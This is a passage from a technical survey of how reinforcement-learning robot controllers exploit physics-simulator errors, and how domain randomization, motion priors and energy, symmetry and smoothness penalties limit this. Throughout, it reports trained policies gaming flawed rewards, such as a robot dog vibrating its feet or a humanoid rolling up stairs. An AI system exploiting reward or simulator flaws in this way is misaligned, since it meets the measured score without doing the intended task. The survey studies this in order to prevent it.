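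### Dojo: an engine with hard contacts

Howell, Le Cleac'h and colleagues (2022), in *Dojo*, present an engine designed to simulate contact more accurately than MuJoCo. Dojo enforces the Signorini conditions and uses the round friction cone. To make the equations solvable, it starts from a softened version of the contact law,

g · f_N = κ

where g is the gap and f_N is the perpendicular force. If κ is positive, there is a small force even across a gap. The solver reduces κ towards zero until the contact is almost perfectly hard. Dojo also uses a variational integrator, a time-stepping method that conserves momentum and keeps energy errors bounded.

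Howell and colleagues dropped a model of the humanoid robot Atlas onto a flat floor in both engines and measured how far its feet sank:

| Physics step | MuJoCo | Dojo |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | simulation failed | no overlap |
| 10 ms | 28 mm | no overlap |
| 1 ms | 46 mm | no overlap |

In MuJoCo, the feet sank further with the smaller time step. The larger time step had probably damped the landing too strongly, as in the earlier point-mass example, which made the floor seem stiffer than it was. The comparison changes only the time step, so it doesn't show how much the overlap would shrink with stiffer contacts.

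Dojo did better in two other tests. When a box slid across a floor, the pyramid approximation of friction made it drift sideways in both engines. With the round cone, the box moved straight in Dojo and rotated slightly in MuJoCo. When a humanoid floated with no contacts, its energy and momentum drifted in MuJoCo at every step size. Dojo conserved momentum to within rounding error, and the energy only oscillated slightly.

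Howell and colleagues trained linear policies for HalfCheetah and Ant in Dojo, using the random search method from Mania and colleagues. The policies moved both bodies forward with a 50 ms time step, while the researchers report that MuJoCo needed a 10 ms step to stay stable. A simple search can therefore find a gait without soft contacts, although softness may still make the search easier. The HalfCheetah episodes lasted only four seconds, and the researchers don't compare the gaits with ones trained in MuJoCo, so the experiment doesn't show whether hard contacts prevent strange gaits.

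Dojo also makes errors. It computes contact forces once per step, so with a 50 ms step the timing of a landing can be wrong by nearly 50 ms. Howell and colleagues expect their method to remain slower than MuJoCo's, and they can't guarantee that the solver will find a solution at every step. They had not yet tested whether policies trained in Dojo transfer better to real robots.

### What current engines check

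Several newer tools keep MuJoCo's soft contacts and gain speed by running many simulations at once. MuJoCo Warp is a version of MuJoCo for graphics processors, and the Newton physics engine can use it as a solver. *mjlab* (Zakka, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents a robot-learning framework built entirely on MuJoCo Warp.

mjlab can model motor delay and the loss of available torque at high speed. It also ends an episode if any value becomes infinite or undefined, and it saves the preceding states so that a researcher can replay the failure. This catches a simulation that explodes, but not a gait that gains a little energy on every stride.

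Zakka and colleagues link to videos of a humanoid running naturally in simulation and on hardware. The reward for that task penalises foot slip, abrupt commands and violations of joint limits, so the natural gait isn't clear evidence that the contacts are accurate.

Errors can also come from the software around the engine, and a better contact solver would not fix those. mjlab's *Changelog* records that some motor settings used to replace a model's rotor inertia with zero unless the user specified a value. Zero rotor inertia can make a policy fail in MuJoCo, as the earlier transfer from Isaac Gym showed. In another fault, changing a body's mass left related quantities out of date and silently broke the physics.

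No published test of MuJoCo Warp, Newton, Isaac Lab or mjlab appears to have involved training policies specifically to find physics errors. The Control Suite's check is the closest precedent, but it covered one engine and a fixed set of tasks.

### Can repair ever be enough?

One argument against relying on repairs is that every engine has some error, because its time steps and solver tolerances can't be zero. Training favours any error that raises the return, including those that remain after each repair. Sims warned that evolution would exploit "even round-off errors".

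A simulator error matters only if a controller can earn meaningfully more reward by exploiting it. Arithmetic with 32-bit numbers is accurate to about one part in ten million. Even if rounding raised HalfCheetah's speed by that fraction at each of the 5,000 physics steps in an episode, a return of 6,000 would rise by less than 3 points. Such a gain would be hard to detect during training. If returns vary by 200 points between episodes, comparing two sets of 230 episodes can't reliably reveal a difference of less than about 40 points.

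A repair can also leave little or no reward for exploiting a larger error. In the earlier calculation, repeated launches at 5.4 metres per second gave HalfCheetah a return of about 3,800. Capping each launch at 1 metre per second would reduce the return to about 700, and the torque penalty could remove up to 600 of that.

A repair that makes an exploit earn less reward than the best running gait may not be enough, because learning can still get stuck on the exploit before it finds that gait.

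The reply works well for errors that shrink steadily as the engine becomes more accurate. It is less convincing for bugs such as the false contacts in PhysX, which came from a fixed threshold and could throw a can at 22 metres per second. Good average accuracy, as in the Dojo tests or the comparison of five engines, doesn't limit the largest error a policy can find.

A more direct test would reward a policy for the surplus energy it draws from the engine. If long training with many random seeds produced only a surplus too small to affect the return, the repair could reasonably be considered sufficient for that body and reward. A new body or a more generous reward would need its own test.

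## What does domain randomization prevent, and what does it miss?

Repairing a simulator requires knowing where it is wrong, but domain randomization can be used when some of the right values are unknown. At the start of each episode, the training program randomly samples quantities such as masses, friction coefficients and delays, so the policy is trained in many slightly different simulators. A gait that works in only a few of them usually has a low average return. But if every simulator contains the same error, a policy can exploit it as easily as before.

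### The objective and a small example

Let μ be the list of randomized parameters, p the distribution they come from, and R(π, μ) the expected return of policy π in a simulator with those parameters. Training looks for the policy that maximizes

J(π) = E_{μ∼p} [ R(π, μ) ]

which is the average return over all the simulators that p can produce.

Suppose there are ten equally likely simulators. A physics exploit scores 10 in one of them and 0 in the other nine, while an ordinary gait scores 4 in all ten. Training only in the simulator where the exploit works would favour the exploit, 10 to 4. Training across all ten favours the ordinary gait, because the exploit's average score drops to 1.

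The outcome depends on how common the error is and how much it pays:

| Simulators with the error | Exploit's score there | Exploit's average | Ordinary gait's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 of 10 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 of 10 | 50 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 of 10 | 10 | 10 | 4 |

Randomization doesn't help against an error that all ten simulators share. This can easily happen if an engineer randomizes the robot and the floor but not the physics engine. In the earlier MuJoCo example, a point mass at rest sank 0.4 mm into the floor whatever it weighed, so randomizing its mass or the floor's friction would not make the floor any less soft. The physics step would also stay the same, so a foot could sink just as far before the engine detected the contact.

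Randomizing the robot can still disrupt an exploit that needs precise timing. If a leg has to hit its joint limit at a particular moment in the stride, a heavier shin may make it arrive too late. But if the floor pushes back too hard at every landing, a policy could probably exploit that at many different masses. To make that exploit unreliable, an engineer could also randomize the contact time constant and the physics step, while keeping the control step fixed.

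### Noise and the Khepera robot

The idea is older than deep reinforcement learning. In 1995, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, evolved small neural networks to control a Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than 6 cm across. They measured the noise in its sensors and motors, then evolved controllers in simulations with no noise, the measured noise or twice that amount. There were two tasks, avoiding obstacles and approaching a lamp, with five runs per task at each noise level. The researchers then rated how closely the real robot's behaviour matched the simulation, on a scale up to 10:

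| Noise in simulation | Avoiding obstacles | Approaching a lamp |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| as measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| twice as measured | 6.8 | 5.4 |

These are subjective ratings of a few runs, but two of the failures show controllers exploiting the noise setting. In the simulation without noise, one controller always turned exactly 90 degrees and circled the arena indefinitely, which scored well. The real robot never turned exactly the same way twice, so it couldn't settle into the circuit. The controller was also blind on one side, and the robot hit objects.

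Another controller needed the doubled noise to approach the lamp. Each of its two light sensors drove the wheel on the opposite side, and both sensors were barely lit when the robot faced the lamp. In simulation, noise occasionally raised both readings enough to drive the robot forward. The real sensors were less noisy, so the real robot jittered from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly and sometimes backed into the rear wall.

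Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, argues that controllers come to depend on a particular noise level because the noise is the same in every trial. If the level changes between trials, these controllers will sometimes fail. Domain randomization applies the same principle by drawing new parameters for each episode.

Jakobi also recommends different amounts of variation for different parts of a simulation. Features modelled on the real world should vary slightly, to cover errors in the model. Features that exist only to complete the simulation should vary so much that a reliable controller has to ignore them.

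In one experiment, a Khepera robot had to notice which side of a corridor a light was on and turn that way at a T-junction. Jakobi simulated two separate corridors instead of a junction. When the robot reached the end of the first, the program moved it to the middle of the second, facing the wall. This left a false wall behind the robot where the first corridor should have been. Jakobi made the sensor readings from that wall high in some trials, low in others and random in the rest, so a reliable controller couldn't depend on them. He also varied the corridor's width from 13 to 23 cm. He reports that controllers that scored reliably in simulation were extremely robust on the real robot.

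The method requires that the different versions of a false feature have nothing in common. Jakobi says the hardest part is identifying the false features. An engineer who suspects a soft floor can randomize its softness, but few people would have thought to randomize the triangle threshold that caused PhysX's false contacts.

In *Running Across the Reality Gap*, Jakobi later applied his approach to an eight-legged robot with 16 motors. The simulation added up the legs' forward and backward movements without computing contact forces. It gave less weight to legs that were higher off the ground and subtracted penalties for instability and for dragging the belly. Controllers therefore scored best by walking properly, lifting each leg as it swung forward. According to Jakobi, the evolved controllers walked well on the real robot, though he had no position measurements to show it.

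Jakobi found that he didn't need to vary the simulation at all, so this early success in legged robots is better evidence for a carefully designed scoring rule than for randomization.

### Does a walking robot need randomization?

*Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (Xie, Da and colleagues, 2020) traces the modern method of randomizing a robot's dynamics to experiments with a robot arm that pushed objects. For that 2018 study, researchers trained policies entirely in simulation to adapt to different dynamics. The real arm moved an object to its target about as well as the simulated one, even with significant calibration errors. The task involved contact and friction, but unlike a walking robot, the arm didn't have to keep its balance.

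Xie and colleagues tested whether a four-legged robot, the Unitree Laikago, needed randomization too. Earlier policies for the Laikago had failed to transfer directly from simulation, even with randomization, and needed further adaptation on the robot.

The new policies learned in Isaac Gym, with a reward for following rough sketches of a trot and a pace, a gait in which both legs on one side swing together. They transferred directly to the robot without any randomization. The researchers then made conditions harder until the robot could no longer stay balanced for 10 seconds:

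| Greatest difficulty handled | Trot, simulation | Trot, robot | Pace, simulation | Pace, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra mass | 9 kg | 10 kg | 20 kg | 8 kg |
| Delay | 17 ms | 16 ms | 17 ms | 16 ms |
| Uphill slope | 11° | 4° | 13° | 4° |
| Downhill slope | 6° | 6° | 11° | 6° |

The simulation figures average three policies, while the robot figures come from one policy per gait. The simulator was accurate about delay but overestimated how steep a slope the robot could climb. Even so, the policies had a wide margin for the errors that mattered in ordinary walking. For example, the Laikago's actual delay was usually less than 4 ms, compared with 15 to 19 ms for the Minitaur. This difference may help explain why researchers disagree about the need for randomization.

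Two design choices mattered more than randomization. One was to give the policy an estimate of the body's velocity. Without it, the pacing robot couldn't control its sideways speed and often fell over. The other was to use a low position gain, the k_p in the earlier equation for target joint angles. An error of 0.1 radians in the joint angle produces 4 newton metres of torque at the default gain of 40, but 16 at a gain of 160. With the higher gain, the robot moved stiffly and was sensitive to the timing of its footfalls. If a foot had not landed on time, the robot sometimes kicked it backwards.

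Randomization did not fix either problem on the robot, and in simulation it made some of these policies less robust. For the pace without velocity estimates, it raised the longest tolerable delay from 12 to 38 ms, but it reduced the extra mass the robot could carry from 18 to 9 kg, even though mass was one of the randomized parameters. The strongest sideways push the robot could withstand also fell, from 22 to 13 newtons. Adding sideways pushes to training did not make up for the missing velocity estimate either, because a policy can't correct a sideways drift that it can't sense.

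Randomization did help with delay, the one parameter that caused real problems in the tests. Policies trained without delay failed when it exceeded 17 ms. A policy trained with random delays of up to 20 ms could handle 32 ms, both in simulation and on the robot. Xie and colleagues recommend using a second simulation to find which parameters cause failures, then randomizing only those.

Their results are good evidence that a legged robot can walk without randomization, but they are less informative about the strange gaits in the benchmarks, because the reward kept the policies close to a chosen gait and left less room to exploit the engine. The researchers also expect a larger reality gap for running and jumping.

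### The hexapod with stiff joints

A parameter can matter even if the model omits it. *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports an example with Saturn Lite, a 32 kg six-legged robot. The researchers had randomized the usual properties, including mass, ground friction and motor strength. The real robot could walk backwards, but it fell when it tried to walk forwards.

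The missing parameter was static friction, which resists a joint even when it is barely moving. Hu and colleagues modelled each joint as

I q̈ + B q̇ = τ − b · sign(q̇)

where q is the joint angle, I is the inertia, τ is the motor torque, B is the viscous friction and b is the static friction. For simplicity, they assumed that b stays the same once the joint starts moving.

They measured the lower-leg motors of Saturn Lite and of the Go1, a common four-legged robot:

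| Motor property | Go1 | Saturn Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Inertia | 0.0121 kg m² | 0.0145 kg m² |
| Viscous friction, B | 0.034 N m s/rad | 0.070 N m s/rad |
| Static friction, b | 0.048 N m | 0.442 N m |
| Static friction as a share of maximum torque | 0.13% | 0.98% |

Saturn Lite's joints have waterproof seals, and removing the sealing rings from a motor reduced its static friction by 70%.

Randomizing viscous friction can't substitute for static friction, because no value of the viscous coefficient B gives the right friction at both low and high speeds. At 0.1 radians per second, Saturn Lite's viscous friction is only 0.007 newton metres, while its static friction is 0.442. B would have to be 63 times larger for viscous friction to match static friction at that speed. At 5 radians per second, the larger B would resist the joint with 22 newton metres, about half the motor's maximum torque.

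When the researchers simulated static friction at its measured value from the start, the robot stood still throughout training. They suspect that friction filtered out the small, irregular movements of an untrained policy. Adding friction after a policy had learned to walk also failed, and increasing it gradually produced policies that jittered badly on the real robot.

The solution was to randomize static friction between 0 and 1.2 times the measured value. Some simulated robots then had almost no friction, which made early learning easier. Randomization was useful here partly because it helped training escape a local optimum.

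Hu and colleagues compared this approach with ordinary randomization and with a neural network that had learned to predict the motors' torque, similar to the one for ANYmal. They also tested each policy in a second simulator, Webots:

| Training method | In Webots | On the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Randomization without static friction | best of the three | walked backwards, fell when walking forwards |
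| Learned motor model | behaved abnormally and failed | walked unsteadily on flat ground, couldn't climb stairs |
| Randomization with static friction | jittered and jumped, but managed stairs | walked stably and managed stairs |

The learned motor model was at a disadvantage because its data came only from the robot walking backwards on flat ground. The real robot fell when it ran the policy that had done best in Webots, the second simulator. Webots apparently had the same error in how it modeled the joints as the first simulator, so testing there couldn't reveal the problem.

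The case that static friction caused the failure is fairly strong, since adding it allowed the robot to walk forwards and climb stairs. But Hu and colleagues describe the outcomes without giving the number of trials. The size of the effect is also surprising, because the friction was below 1% of the maximum torque. They measured the motors without a load, so the friction may have been higher when the joints were carrying the robot.

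Software can also accidentally remove a parameter that randomization is meant to vary. Versions of mjlab before 1.3.0 (April 2026), a robot-learning framework built on MuJoCo Warp, could replace the joint friction specified in a robot's model file with zero unless the user set a value. Scaling the friction by a random factor would then have no effect, because any multiple of zero is zero.

### Wide ranges can produce slow gaits

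Randomizing everything over a wide range may catch important errors that narrower randomization misses, but it also penalizes good gaits that work only under certain conditions, because the controller is scored on its average performance across all conditions.

Domain randomization can reject a fast gait that would work on the real robot, in the same way that it rejects an exploit. Suppose a fast gait scores 6 if the delay is below 10 ms and 0 if it is longer, while a slow gait always scores 4. The fast gait is better on the real robot, which has a delay of 4 ms. If training draws delays uniformly between 0 and 12 ms, the fast gait averages 5 and training favours it. If the range is 0 to 20 ms, the fast gait averages only 3 and training favours the slow one.

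In experiments by Xie and colleagues, trotting policies reached 1.1 metres per second without randomization but only 0.9 with it, both in simulation and on the robot. The robot already walked reliably, so it lost 18% of its speed for little benefit.

The ranges themselves vary widely between studies:

| Parameter | Laikago (Xie and colleagues) | Saturn Lite (Hu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 0.8 to 1.2 times the default | 2 kg lighter to 3 kg heavier |
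| Inertia of body parts | 0.5 to 1.5 times | not listed |
| Rotor inertia | not listed | 0.8 to 1.2 times |
| Position gain | default ± 20 N m/rad | 0.95 to 1.05 times |
| Motor strength | not listed | 0.8 to 1.2 times |
| Viscous joint friction | not listed | 0.8 to 1.2 times |
| Static joint friction | not listed | 0 to 1.2 times |
| Ground friction | not listed | 0.2 to 2 times |
| Delay | 0 to 20 ms | not listed |
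| Centre of mass | not listed | ± 25 cm |
| Pushes | none | change of 1 m/s every 8 seconds |

Neither list includes the contact time constant or the physics timestep, so these ranges would do little to prevent an exploit that depends on a soft floor or a coarse timestep.

Copying these ranges to a humanoid would also be risky. A 25 cm shift in the centre of mass could be manageable for a six-legged robot but make a two-legged one impossible to balance. The ranges should reflect how uncertain the engineer is about the particular robot.

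Randomizing a body's moments of inertia independently can produce a combination that no solid object could have. Since March 2026, mjlab has been able to randomize mass, centre of mass and inertia together in a physically consistent way. It can also randomize friction for particular pairs of surfaces and apply brief pushes during an episode.

### Measuring the robot

Measuring the robot is the most direct alternative to a wide randomization range. Hu and colleagues commanded an unloaded motor to follow a sine wave, recorded its movement, and found the inertia and friction values that best fit the recording. Gao and colleagues applied the same idea more broadly, correcting their humanoid simulator with recordings from the real G1.

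A good measurement lets the engineer randomize over a narrow range, which should reduce speed less. But measurements cover only the effects that someone thought to measure, and a joint's friction can change as the joint wears, so some randomization around the measured value is still reasonable.

The joint equation can also reduce the number of parameters to randomize. Viscous friction and the motor controller's damping both resist movement in proportion to speed, so Hu and colleagues note that only one needs to vary.

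### Adapting while walking

The policy can also estimate the robot's properties as it moves. Hu and colleagues did this with Rapid Motor Adaptation, which trains a teacher policy and then a student. The teacher receives information that a real robot wouldn't have, such as its exact mass, joint friction and ground friction, which a neural network compresses into a short code. A second network learns to predict that code from recent sensor readings and motor commands, and the student learns to copy the teacher's actions using this prediction.

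A policy that adapts can switch gaits instead of using one cautious gait everywhere. In the delay example, it could use the fast gait when the delay was short and the slow one when it was long. With delays from 0 to 20 ms, it would average 5, compared with 4 for the slow gait alone.

The same ability can bring back an exploit. In the first example, a policy that recognized the faulty simulator could use the exploit there and the ordinary gait in the other nine. It would average

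0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6

which beats the ordinary gait's 4. The policy might still walk normally on a real robot, but only if the robot's sensor readings looked more like those from the nine sound simulators.

Adaptation also may not compensate for an effect that was absent from training. All three of Hu's training methods used Rapid Motor Adaptation, but the policy trained without static friction still fell when walking forwards.

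### Training against an adversary

A stricter approach is to optimize for the worst simulator instead of the average:

max over π of min over μ of R(π, μ)

Under this rule, the exploit from the first example scores 0 because it fails in at least one simulator. It would still score 0 if it worked in nine of the ten simulators, or if it received a reward of 50 in one of them. The ordinary gait scores 4, so it wins unless all ten simulators share the error that the exploit depends on.

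The rule can make policies even more cautious, since a fast gait also scores 0 if it fails in just one simulator. The engineer has to choose the permitted conditions carefully, because one unrealistic extreme can determine the result.

In practice, the adversary is often a second model that learns to disturb the robot. Hu and colleagues describe a method for legged robots that trains the policy and a disturbance model against each other to make the policy more robust. But an adversary that can only push the robot can't stiffen the floor or shorten the physics step. A gait that gets energy from a contact error may survive the pushes, particularly if the extra energy helps the robot recover.

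## Do motion data and smoothness penalties produce sound gaits?

Besides using domain randomization to vary the simulator, a designer can change the reward, either to favour movement that resembles recordings or to penalise wasted energy, asymmetry and abrupt commands. Both approaches remove many ugly gaits, and some of the resulting policies work on real robots. But these rewards mostly don't check the forces the engine computes, so a gait can score well and still depend on a physics error.

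### Tracking a recording

Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMimic*, trained simulated characters to copy motion-capture clips, which record how an actor's joints move. Most clips lasted between half a second and five seconds. The policy senses the body's state and its phase, a number that rises from 0 to 1 over the clip, and outputs target joint angles 30 times a second. The imitation reward at each step is

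0.65 exp(−2P) + 0.1 exp(−0.1V) + 0.15 exp(−40E) + 0.1 exp(−10C)

The four letters stand for squared differences between the character and the clip:

- P adds up the errors in joint rotation, in radians.
- V adds up the errors in joint speed.
- E adds up the distances of the hands and feet from their targets, in metres.
- C is the error in the position of the centre of mass.

A perfect match scores 1. If each of the humanoid's 12 joints is off by 0.1 radians, the first term falls by 21%, and at 0.3 radians it falls by 88%. When the character also has a task, such as hitting a target, imitation counts for 70% of the reward and the task for 30%.

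No term in this formula measures force. If one foot sinks 1 cm into the floor and everything else matches the clip, the reward drops by only 0.0006. The reward therefore barely discourages the policy from shallow penetration, or from using whatever push the engine adds when it corrects the overlap.

The simulation settings probably prevented some errors regardless of the reward. The physics step was 0.83 milliseconds, a twelfth of HalfCheetah's, and the policy issued 30 commands a second, so it couldn't command a vibration faster than 15 Hz. But these settings don't explain the whole improvement, because policies trained without a motion clip in the same project still moved unnaturally.

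### Starting mid-flip and stopping after a fall

*DeepMimic* relies on two episode rules, and the backflips described earlier went wrong without them. **Reference-state initialization** starts each episode at a random point in the clip, so the character can earn reward for a mid-air rotation before it has learned to jump. **Early termination** ends the episode when a body part such as the torso or head touches the ground, and the character earns nothing for the remaining time.

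The table gives the average return with both changes and with only one of them, as a fraction of the possible range:

| Training episodes | Walk | Spinkick | Sideflip | Backflip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both changes | 0.980 | 0.848 | 0.823 | 0.791 |
| Early termination only | 0.981 | 0.858 | 0.717 | 0.730 |
| Random starts only | 0.974 | 0.358 | 0.355 | 0.379 |

Early termination made a large difference to the acrobatic skills and almost none to walking. The returns understate the importance of random starts, making them appear to matter much less than early termination. The backflip policy that hopped backwards was trained without random starts, yet it earned 92% of the return of the policy that flipped.

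The Robohub post left out these returns. Flipping earned more than hopping under the same reward, which supports calling the hop a local optimum, but the margin is small and most of the figures come from a single training run. The returns also show that a character can earn a high imitation score without performing the movement.

Imitating a motion clip can conflict with the task. In a throwing task, a humanoid hit 5% of its targets when it trained only to imitate a baseball pitch, and 75% when it trained on both the imitation and task rewards. With the task reward alone it hit 93%, but it ran towards the target with the ball instead of throwing it. This was a fault in the reward, which depended on how close the ball came to the target, regardless of how it got there. Adding motion data corrected the behaviour but lowered the hit rate.

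### Learning what recorded movement looks like

Tracking works best when the designer knows which clip the character should follow at each moment. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, removed this requirement with adversarial motion priors. A second neural network, the discriminator D, looks at two successive states of a body and scores whether they came from the recordings or from the policy. Training adjusts D to make this sum as small as possible:

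E_data[(D − 1)²] + E_policy[(D + 1)²] + (w/2) E_data[‖∇D‖²]

The first two terms push the score towards 1 for recorded movement and −1 for the policy's movement. The third, with weight w = 10, penalises a score that changes steeply around recorded movements, because a steep score can push the policy past them. Without this penalty, performance fluctuated widely during training and the final movements had visible faults.

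The policy then receives a style reward of

max(0, 1 − 0.25 (D − 1)²)

The style reward is 1 when the discriminator classifies the movement as recorded with full confidence, 0.75 when its output D is zero, and 0 when it classifies the movement as the policy's with full confidence. In the task experiments, the style reward and the task reward each had a weight of 0.5 in the total.

A humanoid trained on 434 seconds of walking, jogging and running from eight people learned to change gait as its target speed rose from 1 to 5 metres per second. Nobody told it which clip to use. On single clips, however, the method usually followed the recording less closely than tracking did:

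| Clip | Average position error, tracking | Average position error, motion prior |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 1.8 cm | 3.0 cm |
| Run | 2.8 cm | 7.5 cm |
| Backflip | 7.6 cm | 15.0 cm |
| Sideflip | 19.1 cm | 12.4 cm |
| Front flip | 27.8 cm | 42.5 cm |

The discriminator's inputs are the speed and rotation of the pelvis, the angles and speeds of the joints, and the positions of the hands and feet relative to the pelvis. They don't include the pelvis's height, any contact force or the location of the floor, so the discriminator can't distinguish a pose with the foot 1 cm inside the floor from one with the foot resting on top. It also compares states a thirtieth of a second apart, with 40 physics steps in between.

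### A robot dog that vibrated

Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) tested the method on the A1, a small four-legged robot, in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*. They used 4.5 seconds of recordings of a German Shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning to replace 13 hand-written reward terms. Most of those terms penalized faults such as large torques, hard foot impacts and joints beyond their limits.

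The researchers trained policies to follow a commanded speed with the motion prior, with the 13 terms, or with neither. They compared the policies' cost of transport, which is the motors' positive mechanical work divided by the product of the robot's weight and the distance travelled. A cost of transport of 14 means that for each metre forward, the motors did enough work to lift the robot 14 metres.

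| Commanded speed | Cost with neither | Cost with 13 terms | Cost with motion prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m/s | 14.03 | 1.54 | 1.07 |
| 0.8 m/s | 8.00 | 1.37 | 0.93 |
| 1.2 m/s | 6.05 | 1.40 | 1.02 |
| 1.6 m/s | 5.18 | 1.41 | 1.12 |

The policy trained with neither motion data nor smoothness penalties moved by vibrating its feet violently against the ground. It followed the commanded speed more closely than the other two policies at three of the four speeds, so it was an excellent controller by the task reward alone. Escontrela and colleagues considered it too dangerous to run on the robot.

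This closely matches the rumoured vibrating gait on benchmarks, although the A1 isn't one of the standard benchmark bodies. The paper says the policy exploited inaccurate simulator dynamics, but it reports no rerun with altered physics. The task reward was certainly flawed, because it ignored effort and impacts. The motors did a lot of work, so the physics engine wasn't moving the robot without effort, but a contact error could still have helped turn the vibration into forward movement.

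With the motion prior, the policy ran on the real A1, where it paced at 1 metre per second and switched to a canter when the commanded speed rose to 2. This result can't be credited to the prior alone, because the researchers also randomized friction, body mass and motor gains and pushed the robot during training. The 13-term reward also led to moderate energy use, so the clearest advantage of the recordings is that nobody has to write and balance those terms.

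### Penalising energy

Motion data isn't the only way to get an animal-like gait. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, trained the A1 without any recordings, using the reward

20v* − 20|v − v*| − v_side² − ω² − 0.04 τ·q̇

Here v* is the target speed, v the forward speed, v_side the sideways speed and ω the turning rate. The first term is the survival bonus. The last term adds up each motor's torque times its joint's speed, which gives the total mechanical power.

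The bonus is well chosen. A robot that stands still with no motor power scores zero, because the bonus cancels the penalty for missing the target speed. A robot that walks straight at the target speed scores 20v* minus the energy penalty. At 0.375 metres per second, walking scores higher than standing if it uses less than about 190 watts.

Separate policies for three target speeds learned three gaits. In simulation, Fu and colleagues compared their energy use with that of a conventional controller that uses fixed gaits and doesn't minimize energy:

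| Target speed | Learned gait | Energy per metre, learned | Energy per metre, conventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 m/s | walk | 30.7 | 87.0 |
| 0.9 m/s | trot | 41.2 | 77.2 |
| 1.5 m/s | bounce | 90.7 | 93.9 |

The saving was 65% for the walk but only 3% for the bounce. The real robot's feet touched down in the same order as in simulation, which is good evidence that the gaits didn't depend on a peculiarity of the simulator. Speed matched less closely, with the bounce averaging 1.44 metres per second in simulation and 1.71 on the robot.

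An energy penalty should discourage violent vibration, since it makes the motors work hard, but it could encourage a different exploit. The penalty counts the work done by the motors, so if the floor supplies surplus energy at each landing, the motors can do less and the reward goes up. In the formula above, negative power also lowers the penalty, so if a physics engine error threw a leg forward and a motor braked it, the braking would count as an energy saving.

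### Penalising asymmetry

In *Learning Symmetric and Low-Energy Locomotion*, Yu, Turk and Liu (2018) combined a stronger energy penalty with a penalty for treating left and right differently. They compared the policy's commands rather than measuring the symmetry of the gait itself, because that requires a whole stretch of movement and an untrained policy doesn't yet produce regular steps.

*Learning Humanoid Locomotion with Perceptive Internal Model* (2024) uses a similar penalty. In simplified form it is

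‖ M(π(s)) − π(M(s)) ‖²

where π(s) is the policy's command in state s and M swaps left and right. If the policy lifts the left knee in one state, it should lift the right knee by the same amount in the mirror image of that state.

When Yu and colleagues removed the mirror penalty, learning took significantly more trials and produced asymmetric gaits. They had also applied forces during training that helped the characters balance and move forward, then gradually reduced them. With the penalty but without these forces, the policies failed to stay balanced, to move forward, or both.

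The mirror penalty controls how the policy responds to each state, so it controls the gait only indirectly. A perfectly symmetric policy could still limp on its left leg if it would limp on its right leg from the mirrored starting pose. It could also hop with both feet together and gain the same surplus energy from the floor under each foot.

Symmetry can be the wrong goal. Older versions of Walker2d gave the two feet unequal friction by mistake, and a mirror penalty would have hidden this by making the gait look normal.

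### Penalising abrupt commands

The simplest smoothness penalty subtracts a multiple of the change between successive commands,

−0.01 ‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖

This penalty was one of the 13 reward terms that Escontrela and colleagues replaced. With this weight, a HalfCheetah policy that switched all six commands between −1 and 1 at every step would lose only 49 points per episode, less than 1% of a good score. The right weight depends on the rest of the reward.

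Because this penalty is part of the reward, the policy has to learn its effect by trial and error. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes earlier reports that such penalties can increase oscillation when rewards are sparse.

A more direct method adds the penalty to the function that trains the network. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced one called CAPS, which *L2C2* (2022) writes in essentially this form:

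(λ_T/2) ‖μ(s) − μ(s′)‖² + (λ_S/2) ‖μ(s) − μ(s̃)‖²

Here μ(s) is the policy's average command in state s, s′ is the next state, and s̃ is a copy of s with random noise added. The first term makes successive commands similar. The second makes commands similar in similar states, which should help if the real robot's sensors are noisy or its dynamics differ from the simulation. Each λ sets the strength of its term.

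CAPS made a real quadrotor's commands significantly smoother and reduced its power consumption, according to *Image-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Autonomous Miniature Racing Car* (2023). A quadrotor has no feet, so this result is little evidence about contacts. Among legged robots, the A1's cost-of-transport figures come from training with a command-change penalty, but the penalty's effect can't be separated from that of the other 12 reward terms.

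*L2C2* warns that too much smoothing can prevent the policy from learning the best behaviour, because making each command resemble the next pulls the policy towards a constant output. Fast running needs some abrupt changes, particularly when a foot lands.

Humanoid researchers often limit how sharply the policy can react to its inputs. This is called a Lipschitz constraint, and it requires that for any two inputs x and y

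‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖

for some constant L. With L = 2, a change of 0.1 in the input can't change the output by more than 0.2. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) enforces the constraint by dividing each layer's weights by the largest factor by which that layer can stretch its input. *DAMP* (2026) combines an adversarial motion prior for humanoid walking with a penalty on ‖∇ₛ log π(a|s)‖², which measures how strongly a small change in the state alters the policy's choice of command.

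Motion data and smoothness penalties make it harder for a policy to vibrate its feet with rapidly alternating torques. They are less useful against a launch, which can happen within one physics step. A policy could press a limb slowly and smoothly into the floor until the engine abruptly forces it out.

### What 46 people preferred

Hansen and colleagues tested directly whether people can see a difference that the return doesn't show. *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024) describes Puppeteer, a controller for a simulated humanoid with 56 controllable joints. It has two levels:

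1. The lower level learns to track 836 motion-capture clips, given target positions for the head, hands and feet.
2. The upper level learns a task, such as jumping over hurdles, by choosing those targets. The lower level no longer changes.

The comparison method, TD-MPC2, plans with a learned model of the body but uses no motion data. Puppeteer and TD-MPC2 trained with the same task rewards. For the five tasks in the viewing study, these rewards depended on forward speed. Their returns were comparable on every task except climbing stairs, where TD-MPC2 scored higher by rolling up the stairs.

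Forty-six students then watched pairs of ten-second clips and chose the one that looked more natural and human-like. Each of them judged two pairs for each of the five tasks:

| Choice | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
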